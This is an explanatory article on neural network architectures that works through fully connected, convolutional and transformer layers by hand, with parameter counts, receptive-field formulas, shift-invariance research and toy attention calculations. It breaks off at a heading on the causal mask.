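# Convolutional networks, transformers and related architectures: how they work and what they say about model behaviour

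## What an architecture is and what training adds

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. The input might hold the brightness values of a photograph, or numbers that stand for pieces of text. The output might hold a score for each object the photograph could show, or for each word that could come next. The *architecture* of a network is the fixed pattern of these operations. It specifies how many operations there are, what order they run in, and which results feed into which. Designers choose the architecture before training. Training then sets the *parameters*, or weights, the numbers that the architecture leaves unspecified.

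The two best-known architectures are convolutional networks, which researchers developed mainly for images, and transformers, which they developed mainly for text. Both now have many other uses. Both architectures are built from the same small parts, and a network of three neurons is enough to show how those parts work.

### Neurons and layers

A vector is a list of numbers in a fixed order, such as [0.5, 0.6, 0.1]. A neuron takes a vector and returns a single number. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products, and adds another number, the bias. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a neuron with the weights [0.2, 0.3, 0.9] and a bias of 0.5. For the vector above, its weighted sum is 0.1 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87.

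The neuron then passes this sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here the sum is positive, so it stays 0.87. The result is the neuron's *activation*, which depends on the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

Without a nonlinearity such as the kink at zero, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new. If one step computes 2x + 1 and the next multiplies the result by 3, the two together compute 6x + 3, which a single step could have done. However many linear steps a network has, it remains "limited to linear transformations of the input data" (*Neural Networks Asymptotic Behaviours for the Resolution of Inverse Problems*, 2024).

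A *layer* is one stage of computation, in the simplest case a row of neurons that all work on the same input. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every number from the layer before. The layer's output is usually written as h = g(Wx + b), where x is the input vector, W is a grid of weights with one row per neuron, b holds the biases, and g is the activation function. Training sets W and b. The designer normally fixes g in advance, so *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025) counts it as part of the architecture, while noting that some activation functions have trainable parameters.

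### A forward pass by hand

The standard small example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron of the kind then in use, which outputs only 0 or 1, cannot compute XOR. A single ReLU neuron can't either. To return 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must have w₁ + b = 1 and w₂ + b = 1. To return 0 for (0, 0), b must be zero or less. Its output for (1, 1) is then w₁ + w₂ + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2 instead of the required 0.

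Two neurons in a middle, or "hidden", layer solve the problem. Kang, in *L2 deep feedforward networks*, gives a set of weights that works:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sums before ReLU | Hidden activations (h₁, h₂) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

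Each row is one *forward pass*, a single run of an input through all the layers. ReLU changes a number only in the first row, where it turns −1 into 0. This change is essential because without ReLU the network would compute 2 − (x₁ + x₂) and return 2 for the input (0, 0). Jurafsky and Martin point out that, in the two middle rows, the hidden layer gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same pair of activations. The output neuron then has only three cases to separate, which a weighted sum can do. In this sense, a hidden layer re-describes the input in a form that suits the task.

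This network has nine parameters: six weights and three biases. Changing the two output weights from 1 and −2 to 1 and −1 makes the same architecture compute "or", and changing them to 0 and 1 makes it compute "and". The architecture doesn't determine which of these functions the network computes, but it limits which functions are possible. Without the hidden layer, no choice of weights would give XOR.

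### How training finds the weights

Real networks get their weights through training, not by hand. Training starts from small random weights and a *loss*, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose the network above should compute XOR but has output weights 1 and −1, and hold its other parameters fixed. For the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are 2 and 1, so the output is 1 where it should be 0, and the squared error is 1. The gradient for the two output weights is 4 and 2 (twice the error, times each hidden activation). A step of one tenth of the gradient changes the weights to 0.6 and −1.2, which makes the output for (1, 1) 0. The same step lowers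 the output for (0, 1) from a correct 1 to 0.6, which is why training uses many examples and many small steps. Backpropagation, a method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams brought to prominence in 1986, finds the gradient for all layers by working backwards from the loss with the chain rule of calculus. It made large networks practical because, as *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) explains, the computation needed for one training step becomes proportional to that needed for one prediction.

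Kang notes that training finds a sufficiently low loss, not necessarily the lowest one. Two runs from different random starts will usually end with different weights. Deep networks are also harder to train because the gradient for an early layer is a product of factors from all the later layers. When many of those factors are close to zero, little of the training signal reaches the early layer. Two standard parts of modern architectures help with this. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to supply a correction and the gradient has a direct path back. Normalisation rescales the activations at some point in the network to a standard size, which keeps them from becoming too large or too small as they pass from layer to layer.

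### Architecture, weights, training and software

XOR happens to describe a stairway lamp with a switch at each end, where flipping either switch changes the light. Imagine a program that reads the two switches, hands their positions to the small network, and lights the lamp when the output exceeds 0.5. Four different things now determine whether the lamp works:

- the architecture, with its two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output;
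- the nine trained weights and biases;
- the training data and objective, here the four rows of correct answers and the squared error;
- the program around the network, which reads the switches and applies the threshold.

If the lamp doesn't work as intended, any of the four could be the cause. The designer may have left out the hidden layer or stopped training too early. Someone may have mislabelled one of the four rows. Or the programmer may have typed "below 0.5" instead of "above", which would make the lamp do the opposite of what it should even though the network is correct.

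The same division holds for a large language model. Its architecture includes the number and width of its layers and the operations inside them. Jurafsky and Martin list these as "hyperparameters" alongside settings such as the size of the training steps, because the designer chooses both. But the layers remain in the finished model, whereas the step size affects it only through the weights that training produced.

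Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Developers then usually train the same weights further on examples and ratings of good answers, a stage called post-training. Much of what users notice about a chatbot's manner, including what it refuses to do, comes from this stage and can change a great deal without any change to the architecture.

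The surrounding software supplies the prompt that a company places before the user's text, the tools (such as web search) whose results it copies into the input, and the memory that carries notes from one conversation to the next. None of these normally changes the model's weights. When a chatbot greets a returning user by name, the application probably stored the name and inserted it into the new input. The August 2026 release of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) follows the same division, with separate chapters on post-training, retrieval (looking up outside documents) and agents. It covers transformers and their first stage of training in a single chapter. The two usually come together and are easy to confuse.

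Product names make the confusion worse, because a name like "ChatGPT" covers all four things at once. If such a product "cannot" do a task but would succeed with a different prompt or further training of the same network, the architecture is not what prevents it. A claim that the architecture does prevent it is much stronger, because it means that no setting of the weights would work. The XOR argument above illustrates the kind of proof this requires.

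### Why designers do not connect everything to everything

Jurafsky and Martin note that a network with just one hidden layer "can be shown to learn any function". The choice of architecture still matters because it affects how many neurons and training examples are needed to learn a given function.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in image recognition, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has three colour values. A single fully connected neuron that takes the whole image as input therefore needs 150,528 weights, and a layer of 512 such neurons needs about 77 million, as Vulkan's programming tutorial *Image Classification* calculates. That is more than the 60 million parameters in all of AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) used to sort photographs into 1,000 categories in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional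 Neural Networks*. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) counts its parameters layer by layer and finds that the fully connected layers have 58.6 million of the 61 million, or 96%, while the convolutional layers have about 2.3 million.

Besides being large, a fully connected network has to learn the same pattern separately at every position in an image. If a neuron comes to respond to a cat's ear in the top left corner, it does so through the weights attached to the pixels there. An ear in the bottom right corner meets different weights, so the network must learn to detect it from training images that happen to show an ear there. The architecture builds in so little about images that shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way would make them no harder for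 the network to learn than the originals, though a person would see only noise. With so many free parameters, the network can also overfit, which means fitting accidental details of its training images that do not hold for new ones. Course notes from Stanford University give overfitting as a reason to abandon full connectivity for images.

The remedy is to build an assumption into the architecture. An *inductive bias* is anything in place before the network sees data that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, compare the inductive biases of the standard types of layer. They call that of a fully connected layer very weak, because any input can affect any output and no weight is reused. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights at every position, which assumes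 that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

Other kinds of data besides images have structure of this sort. Battaglia and colleagues also imagine a network that has to find the centre of mass of a group of planets, where the order in which the planets are listed doesn't matter. A fully connected network doesn't have this assumption built in. Eight planets can be listed in 40,320 orders, and in the worst case the network would have to learn each one separately. Battaglia and colleagues warn, however, that a built-in assumption that is wrong for the data can rule out good solutions and make the results worse.

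### The main families

The families differ mainly in how information moves between positions, such as pixels in an image or words in a sentence. The entries for the first three families follow Battaglia and colleagues. A token, in the last row, is the unit a transformer processes, such as a piece of a word.

| Family | How information moves between positions | Where the same weights recur |
|---|---|---|
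| Fully connected | From every position to every output at once, each link with its own weight | Nowhere |
| Convolutional | Between neighbouring positions; distant ones combine only after several layers | At every position |
| Recurrent | In order, one step at a time, through a state of fixed size | At every step |
| Transformer | Directly between tokens, however far apart, in proportions that the network computes from the tokens themselves | At every token |

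The mechanism in the last row is *attention*. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 2* (2024) likens it to a convolution whose pattern of connections is learned rather than fixed in advance.

Recurrent networks dominated work on text before transformers, and their central idea is in use again. A recurrent layer reads a sequence from start to finish and keeps a running summary, called its state. At each step it computes a new state from the current input and the previous state: zₜ = g(Wxₜ + Uzₜ₋₁). Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, W is 1, U is 0.5, and g is ReLU. The inputs 4, 0, 2 produce the states 4, 2, 3, and the inputs 0, 4, 1 produce the states 0, 4, 3. Both sequences end in the same state, so nothing the layer does afterwards can depend on which one it read. Real recurrent layers have states of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and training adjusts them to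 keep what is useful, but the size of the state stays fixed however long the text is. The Pennsylvania lecture introduces attention as an answer to this difficulty in carrying information forward.

The most common architectures have changed quickly. *Deep learning* (2017), a technical introduction, listed feedforward (here, fully connected), convolutional and recurrent networks as the three most common forms. By 2024 the transformer was also among them, and *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) said that deep fully connected networks "are rarely used in practice". Jurafsky and Martin now cover transformers in their first volume, on large language models, and recurrent networks in their second. The families also overlap. AlexNet ends with fully connected layers, every standard transformer layer contains them, and some current language models combine attention with recurrent layers.

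The terms "diffusion" and "reasoning model" often appear alongside these names but are not architectures. Diffusion is a way of generating an image or a text by starting from random noise and removing a little of it in each of many forward passes. The network that removes the noise may be convolutional or a transformer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Its layers can be identical to those of a model that answers straight away.

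## Working through a convolutional network by hand

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a *filter* or kernel, across an image in an operation called *convolution*. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath it and adds up the products.

### One filter on one image

Take a 5×5 image that is dark on the left and bright on the right, so that all five rows read 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The filter is 3×3, and each of its rows reads −1, 0, 1. It therefore subtracts the left column of a patch from the right column. The filter fits into the width of the image at three positions:

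| Position of the filter | Pixels it covers in each row | Sum for one row | Sum for three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Right | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |

The filter also fits at three heights. All rows of the image are the same, so the output is a 3×3 grid in which each row is 0, 3, 3. The numbers are high where the image changes from dark to bright. For an image with rows 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the output rows would be −3, −3, 0, and a ReLU after the convolution would turn the negative values into zeros. This filter followed by ReLU detects only edges that go from dark to bright.

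Each filter also has a bias, which is zero here. In a convolution, mathematicians flip the filter before they slide it, and they call the unflipped version cross-correlation. Dumoulin and Visin point out in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) that the two are interchangeable when the weights are learned.

### Equivariance and invariance

If the edge moves one column to the left, each row of the image becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and each output row becomes 3, 3, 0. The response also moves one column to the left. This property is called *translation equivariance*. Shifting the input and then applying the layer gives the same result as applying the layer and then shifting the output, or F(shift(X)) = shift(F(X)). It follows from the shared weights, because the filter does the same arithmetic at every position.

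*Translation invariance* means that the output doesn't change when the input shifts, so F(shift(X)) = F(X). *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) explains that finding where an object is requires equivariance, while naming the object requires invariance. The convolution above is not invariant, because 0, 3, 3 and 3, 3, 0 are different outputs. But in both cases the average over the whole output grid is 2 and the largest value is 3, so a layer that passes on only the average or the maximum discards the position.

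### Channels, stride, padding and pooling

A colour image has three input channels, so a 3×3 filter has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, arranged as one 3×3 grid for each colour. The layer applies each grid to its own colour channel and adds the three results to make one output grid. Each filter produces one output grid, which is a *channel* of the layer's output. A layer with 64 filters therefore has 64 output channels, and every filter in the next layer needs 64 grids, one for each channel.

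The *stride* is the distance between neighbouring positions of the filter. *Padding* is a border, usually of zeros, that the layer adds around its input so that the filter can also be centred on pixels at the edge. For an input i pixels wide, a filter of width k, a stride of s and p zeros on each side, the width of the output is

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Dumoulin and Visin derive the formula by counting how many steps of length s the filter can take before it runs out of room, and adding one for the starting position. The example above has i = 5, k = 3, p = 0 and s = 1, which gives 3. One zero of padding on each side keeps the output at 5. If the stride is then raised to 2, the output shrinks to 3. A 6-pixel input with the same settings also gives 3, because the last step doesn't fit and the filter never reaches the final column.

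*Pooling* also slides a window across the grid, but it has no weights. Max pooling outputs the largest number in each window, and average pooling outputs the mean. Designers usually give pooling a stride of 2 or more, which shrinks the grid and reduces the computation in later layers.

Stride breaks equivariance. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which max pooling with windows of two and a stride of 2 turns into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is shifted by one position, with the number that drops off one end re-entering at the other, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, which is not a shift of the first output. Invariance fails too, because the average of the output goes from 0.5 to 1. Shifting the row by two positions, however, simply shifts the output by one. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant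 neural networks* (2021) shows that a layer with stride s is equivariant only to shifts that are multiples of s. Strides multiply across layers, so five layers with a stride of 2 are together equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

Padding with zeros also means that a network can learn from the border where an object is, even if the network ends by taking the maximum over all positions. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) describe this effect in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. Take a row of five pixels with one zero of padding at each end, and a filter with the weights 0, 0, 1, which copies the pixel to the right of its centre. If only the last pixel is bright, the output is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. If only the first pixel is bright, the output is all zeros, because the copy would fall to the left of the first output position. The maximum is therefore 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

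### Counting parameters and multiplications

A 3×3 layer with 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights and 64 biases, or 36,928 parameters. On a 56×56 grid with padding, it uses every weight once at each of 3,136 positions, for about 116 million multiplications. Doubling the grid's width and height would quadruple the number of multiplications without changing the number of parameters.

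A fully connected layer between the same two sets of activations would link 200,704 inputs to 200,704 outputs and need about 40 billion weights. Sharing weights across positions and connecting each output only to nearby inputs reduces this by a factor of about a million.

### The receptive field

The *receptive field* of an activation is the part of the input that can affect it. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, an activation in the first layer depends on a patch 3 pixels wide. An activation in the second layer depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer activations, whose patches overlap and together span 5 pixels. Every further layer adds one pixel on each side, so L layers give a receptive field 2L + 1 pixels wide. Three layers have the same receptive field as a single 7×7 filter, but use 27 weights per pair of channels instead of 49.

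By this formula, a network would need 112 layers before one activation could depend on the full width of a 224-pixel image. Strides larger than 1 reduce the number of layers needed, because a step of one position on a coarse grid covers several pixels of the original. The general formula starts from 1 and adds (k − 1) × (the product of all earlier strides) for each layer. If the first of three 3×3 layers has a stride of 2, the receptive field is 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels wide instead of 7. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (2025) uses this general formula for networks that simulate materials.

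### A whole classifier

These parts are enough to build a network that decides whether a 5×5 image contains a vertical or a horizontal edge. It has two filters: the one from the first example, and the same filter turned on its side, with the rows −1, −1, −1, then 0, 0, 0, then 1, 1, 1. For the original image, the forward pass goes as follows:

1. The first filter gives rows of 0, 3, 3. The second gives only zeros, because nothing in the image changes from top to bottom.
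2. ReLU leaves both grids as they are.
3. Global average pooling reduces each grid to its mean, which gives 2 and 0.
4. A fully connected layer computes a score for "vertical", 2 − 0 = 2, and a score for "horizontal", 0 − 2 = −2.
5. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The result is 0.98 for "vertical" and 0.02 for "horizontal".

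The network has 26 parameters: 18 filter weights, four weights in the fully connected layer and four biases, which are all zero here. If the edge moves one column to the left, the probability is still 0.98. If it moves one column further, each row of the first filter's output becomes 3, 0, 0, the mean drops to 1, and the probability drops to 0.88. This happens because the edge is so close to the border that only one filter position in each row covers it. So even without stride or padding, this small network is not fully invariant to shifts.

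ResNet-18, a small and widely used image classifier, follows the same sequence at full size:

| Stage | Width and height of the grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224×224 | 3 |
| 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 112×112 | 64 |
| 3×3 max pooling, stride 2 | 56×56 | 64 |
| Four 3×3 convolutions | 56×56 | 64 |
| Four 3×3 convolutions, the first with stride 2 | 28×28 | 128 |
| Four 3×3 convolutions, the first with stride 2 | 14×14 | 256 |
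| Four 3×3 convolutions, the first with stride 2 | 7×7 | 512 |
| Global average pooling | 1×1 | 512 |
| Fully connected layer | – | 1,000 scores |

The 18 in the name refers to the 17 convolutions in the main path plus the fully connected layer. Each time the grid halves in width and height, the number of channels doubles. A typical 3×3 layer then has a quarter as many positions and four times as many weights, so it takes about 116 million multiplications at every stage. The receptive field of the last convolution, by the formula above, is 435 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole image.

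### From LeNet to ConvNeXt

LeNet, which Yann LeCun and colleagues developed for reading handwritten characters, already followed this plan in the 1990s, with convolutions, pooling, and fully connected layers at the end. It showed that backpropagation could find useful filters, which engineers had previously designed by hand. AlexNet (2012) followed the LeNet design on a much larger scale, using graphics processors to train on 1.2 million photographs. It showed that the approach worked on ordinary pictures, not only on small images of characters.

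The next designs were deeper. VGG (2014) stacked small 3×3 filters in up to 19 layers, but its large fully connected layers still held most of its parameters. Other designs replaced such layers with global average pooling. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) reports that this change cuts the 16-layer VGG from about 138 million parameters to about 14 million.

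Adding more layers then became a problem. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained two plain networks on the same photographs, one with 18 layers and one with 34. The deeper one made more errors even on its training images, so overfitting can't be the cause. It also had enough capacity, because it could have matched the shallower one by letting its extra layers pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent failed to find weights that good. With residual connections, the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one by 2.8 percentage points. The largest of these "ResNets" had 152 layers. Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, note that earlier attempts to go beyond about 30 layers had usually made results worse.

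ConvNeXt (2022) was a response to the success of transformers on images. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, took a ResNet with 50 layers and changed it step by step towards the design of a transformer, without adding attention. They measured the accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, after each step:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
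| None (original ResNet-50 and training) | 76.1% |
| Newer training procedure, same architecture | 78.8% |
| Different number of blocks in each stage | 79.4% |
| First layer cuts the image into separate 4×4 patches | 79.5% |
| Depthwise convolutions, and 96 channels instead of 64 | 80.5% |
| Blocks that are wide in the middle and narrow at the ends | 80.6% |
| Depthwise convolution moved to the start of each block | 79.9% |
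| 7×7 filters instead of 3×3 | 80.6% |
| One activation function per block | 81.3% |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4% |

The largest gain, 2.7 points, came from changing only the training. Comparing an old network trained the old way with a new network trained the new way would have made this gain look like an effect of the architecture.

A depthwise convolution applies one filter to each channel separately, and other layers, with 1×1 filters, mix the channels. This makes large filters practical. With 96 input and 96 output channels, an ordinary 7×7 layer has 451,584 weights, while a depthwise one has 4,704. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from going beyond 7×7. Later designs used filters as large as 101×101, according to *WBMM* (2026), though 13×13 did best in one set of extensive tests.

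### Where convolutions are in use today

Transformers have taken over much of image recognition, but convolutional networks remain common where training data are scarce. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *X-Distill*, give medical diagnosis and factory quality control as examples, and they apply a convolutional network to robotics. They trained a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters to reproduce the outputs of a transformer with 304 million, then trained it further on 20 to 25 demonstrations of each task. A robot arm using this network succeeded in 75.6% of 86 real-world trials, compared with 41.9% for a ResNet-18 that had not learned from the transformer. The built-in assumptions of convolution seem to have helped as well, because a transformer of the same size did much worse in simulated tasks after the same preparation.

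A typical medical use of convolutional networks is marking every pixel of a scan that belongs to a blood vessel or a tumour. Go programs such as KataGo have treated the 19×19 board as a small image, with separate channels for black and white stones. With 3×3 filters alone, information takes 18 layers to cross the board from one edge to the other, so adding layers that pool over the whole board can help.

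Many image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, a method called latent diffusion that Bourceanu and colleagues describe as the state of the art. Convolutional layers commonly compress the picture and restore it to full size, even when a transformer removes the noise in between. One way to enlarge a grid is a transposed convolution, in which each number on the small grid adds a copy of the filter, scaled by that number, to the large grid.

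Convolutions are also used in language models, where the filter slides along the text. Suppose one channel holds the numbers 2, 5, 1, 4 for four successive tokens, and the filter gives a weight of 0.5 to the current token, 0.3 to the one before and 0.2 to the one before that. The output for the fourth token is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.3. The filter covers only the current and earlier tokens because the model has to predict the next one. When generating text, the model needs to keep only the last two values for each channel, however long the text is. However, 16 such layers reach back only 32 tokens, so designers combine short convolutions with other ways of moving information between tokens, usually attention. Liquid AI's LFM2.5 and the ZAYA1-8B model are examples from 2026. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026), a running record of language model designs,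 includes both and lists ZAYA1-8B's version as "compressed convolutional attention".

### Mistaking the receptive field for what the network uses

Pixels outside the receptive field given by the formula cannot affect the activation, whatever the weights are. The activation may still make little use of some pixels inside the field, although people often assume it uses them all.

An activation usually depends more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges, because more routes connect it to the central pixels. In a stack of three layers with filters three wide, 27 routes lead from a row of seven pixels to one activation in the third layer. The seven pixels account for 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 of them. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one, so if all weights are equal, the centre has 49 times as much influence as the corner. Luo, Li and colleagues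 (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove for simplified networks that influence approaches a bell curve as layers are added. The width of this curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers, so four times the depth gives about twice the width.

They also measured the effect in a ResNet that labels every pixel of a street scene. Its theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide. The region with a noticeable influence, the *effective receptive field*, was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after it. A circle 150 pixels across covers about 7% of the theoretical square. The region grew during training, so the architecture alone doesn't determine its size.

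The gap matters when a doctor wants to know what a diagnosis is based on. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (dos Santos Silva and Comin, 2026) examines networks that trace blood vessels in microscope images and retinal photographs. The networks relied on a region only about 20 pixels across, whereas a person might follow a vessel along its branches. A wider view helped a little with the retinal images. These results come from two small image collections and a few architectures, and another task could give quite different ones, so researchers have to measure the trained network, for example by changing distant pixels and checking whether the output changes.

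### Assuming that shifts make no difference

*Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) rejects the common textbook claim that convolutional networks recognise an object wherever it appears, as well as the weaker claim that modern networks are at least equivariant. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured the effect on photographs from 160 categories, which they shifted by up to 50 pixels in each direction. Their VGG-16 was on average 9 percentage points less accurate than on centred images. Adding global average pooling after every pooling layer reduced the loss to 5 points. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling window, as expected from the arithmetic of strides.

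To fix this, Zhang blurs the grid slightly before discarding positions. In his example, max pooling then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75 four times for the shifted one, so the averages agree. In a ResNet-50, the strongest blur made the network give the same answer to two shifted copies of an image 2.1 percentage points more often, and accuracy also rose slightly. Singh and colleagues report identical answers for 100% of shifts on three collections of small images. However, their proof concerns shifts in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other, whereas a moving camera brings new scenery into the image.

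Image borders can make a network's answer depend on an object's position even when the stride is 1. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) reports that a network with two padded 3×3 layers, a stride of 1 and global average pooling kept its answer in only 85% of cases after one-pixel shifts. Part of the change came from the images themselves, since each shift replaced a line of pixels with zeros. Kayhan and van Gemert isolated the effect of the border by pasting the same small picture into the top left or bottom right of a black image and training networks to tell which. A ResNet-18 could still do this when the picture was 128 pixels from the nearest border, which is farther than any pixel can be in a standard 224-pixel photograph, where the maximum is 112.

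## Following text through a transformer by hand

A convolutional layer mixes neighbouring positions using the same filter for every input, whereas a transformer computes the proportions of the mixture from each input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it.

This example uses a toy transformer to predict the token that follows "Paris is in". The model has one layer and a vocabulary of five tokens: "Paris", "is", "in", "France" and "the". Its weights are hand-picked rather than trained, but it uses the same operations as a full-size model.

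### Tokens and embeddings

A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Many tokenisers build this list with byte-pair encoding, a 1994 compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to text. The method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a collection of text. In the paper's example, the collection is "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". After four merges, the vocabulary contains "low" and a word-final "er", so the tokeniser can split "lower" into "low" and "er" even though that word is not in the collection.

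Splitting words into pieces is a compromise between a list of whole words, which can't cover every name and compound, and single characters, which would make each text several times longer. Sennrich and colleagues examined 100 rare words from their German training text and found that 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A model can often handle both kinds piece by piece. Vaswani and colleagues used an English–German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens.

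A language model therefore receives token numbers rather than words or letters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, and in many vocabularies a word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one. In the toy vocabulary "Paris" is number 1, which doesn't indicate that the word has five letters or ends in "s". A model can learn spellings only indirectly, from its training text, which is one reason language models have made mistakes when counting letters.

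The first weights in the network form a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for a token is its *embedding*, the vector that represents it at the start. The toy model uses vectors of four numbers:

- "Paris": (1, 0, 0, 0)
- "is": (0, 1, 0, 0)
- "in": (0, 0, 1, 0)

The fourth number is zero for all three tokens, which leaves room for a later result. In the smaller of Vaswani and colleagues' two models, each embedding has 512 numbers, so a table for 37,000 tokens holds about 19 million weights. After training, tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings.

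### Attention

*Attention* moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three grids of weights to produce three shorter vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. One token's query and another token's key determine how much of the second token's value passes to the first.

The toy model predicts the next token from the last one, "in", whose query is (1, 0). The keys and values of the three tokens are:

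| Token | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "is" | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| "in" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The formula for attention is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Q, K and V are grids that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. The raised T means that the rows and columns of K change places, so that QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. (A dot product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results.) The number d is the length of a key, here 2. For the query of "in", the calculation goes as follows:

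| Step | "Paris" | "is" | "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of query and key | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Divide by √2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Raise e to this power | 4.11 | 1 | 2.03 |
| Divide by the total, 7.14 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The last row contains the attention weights, which always add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers: 0.58 × (1, 0) + 0.14 × (0, 1) + 0.28 × (1, 1) = (0.86, 0.42). More than half of the weight is on "Paris", so "in" is said to *attend* mostly to "Paris".

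The name "attention weight" is misleading because these numbers are activations, not parameters. The parameters are the three grids that produce the queries, keys and values.

Dividing by √d keeps the softmax from giving nearly all the weight to one token, which would leave the gradient for the others close to zero. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, as Vaswani and colleagues point out. In their model d = 64, so the typical size of a dot product is 8. Without the division, a token that scores 8 points more than another would get e⁸ times as much weight, or about 3,000 times. Dividing by 8 reduces the gap to 1 point and the ratio to about 2.7.

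### Why there are several heads

One set of attention weights gives each token only one average, so any information "in" takes from both "Paris" and "is" gets blended together. A transformer layer therefore runs several *attention heads* in parallel, each with its own grids for queries, keys and values. If the toy model had a second head with the same keys and values but the query (0, 1) for "in", that head's attention weights would be 0.14, 0.58 and 0.28. Its output would be (0.42, 0.86), mostly from "is".

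Vaswani and colleagues' smaller model has eight heads per layer. Each works with vectors of 64 numbers instead of the full 512, so all eight together need about as much computation as one full-size head. Different heads clearly learned different tasks, and the behaviour of many seemed related to the grammar of the sentence.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads as independent channels that copy information from one token's vector to another's. It separates two functions that the usual formula combines. The query and key grids determine which tokens the information comes from. The value grid, together with an output grid that converts the result back to full length, determines what the head copies. In the toy model, changing the values would not affect the weights 0.58, 0.14 and 0.28.

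### What the causal mask forbids

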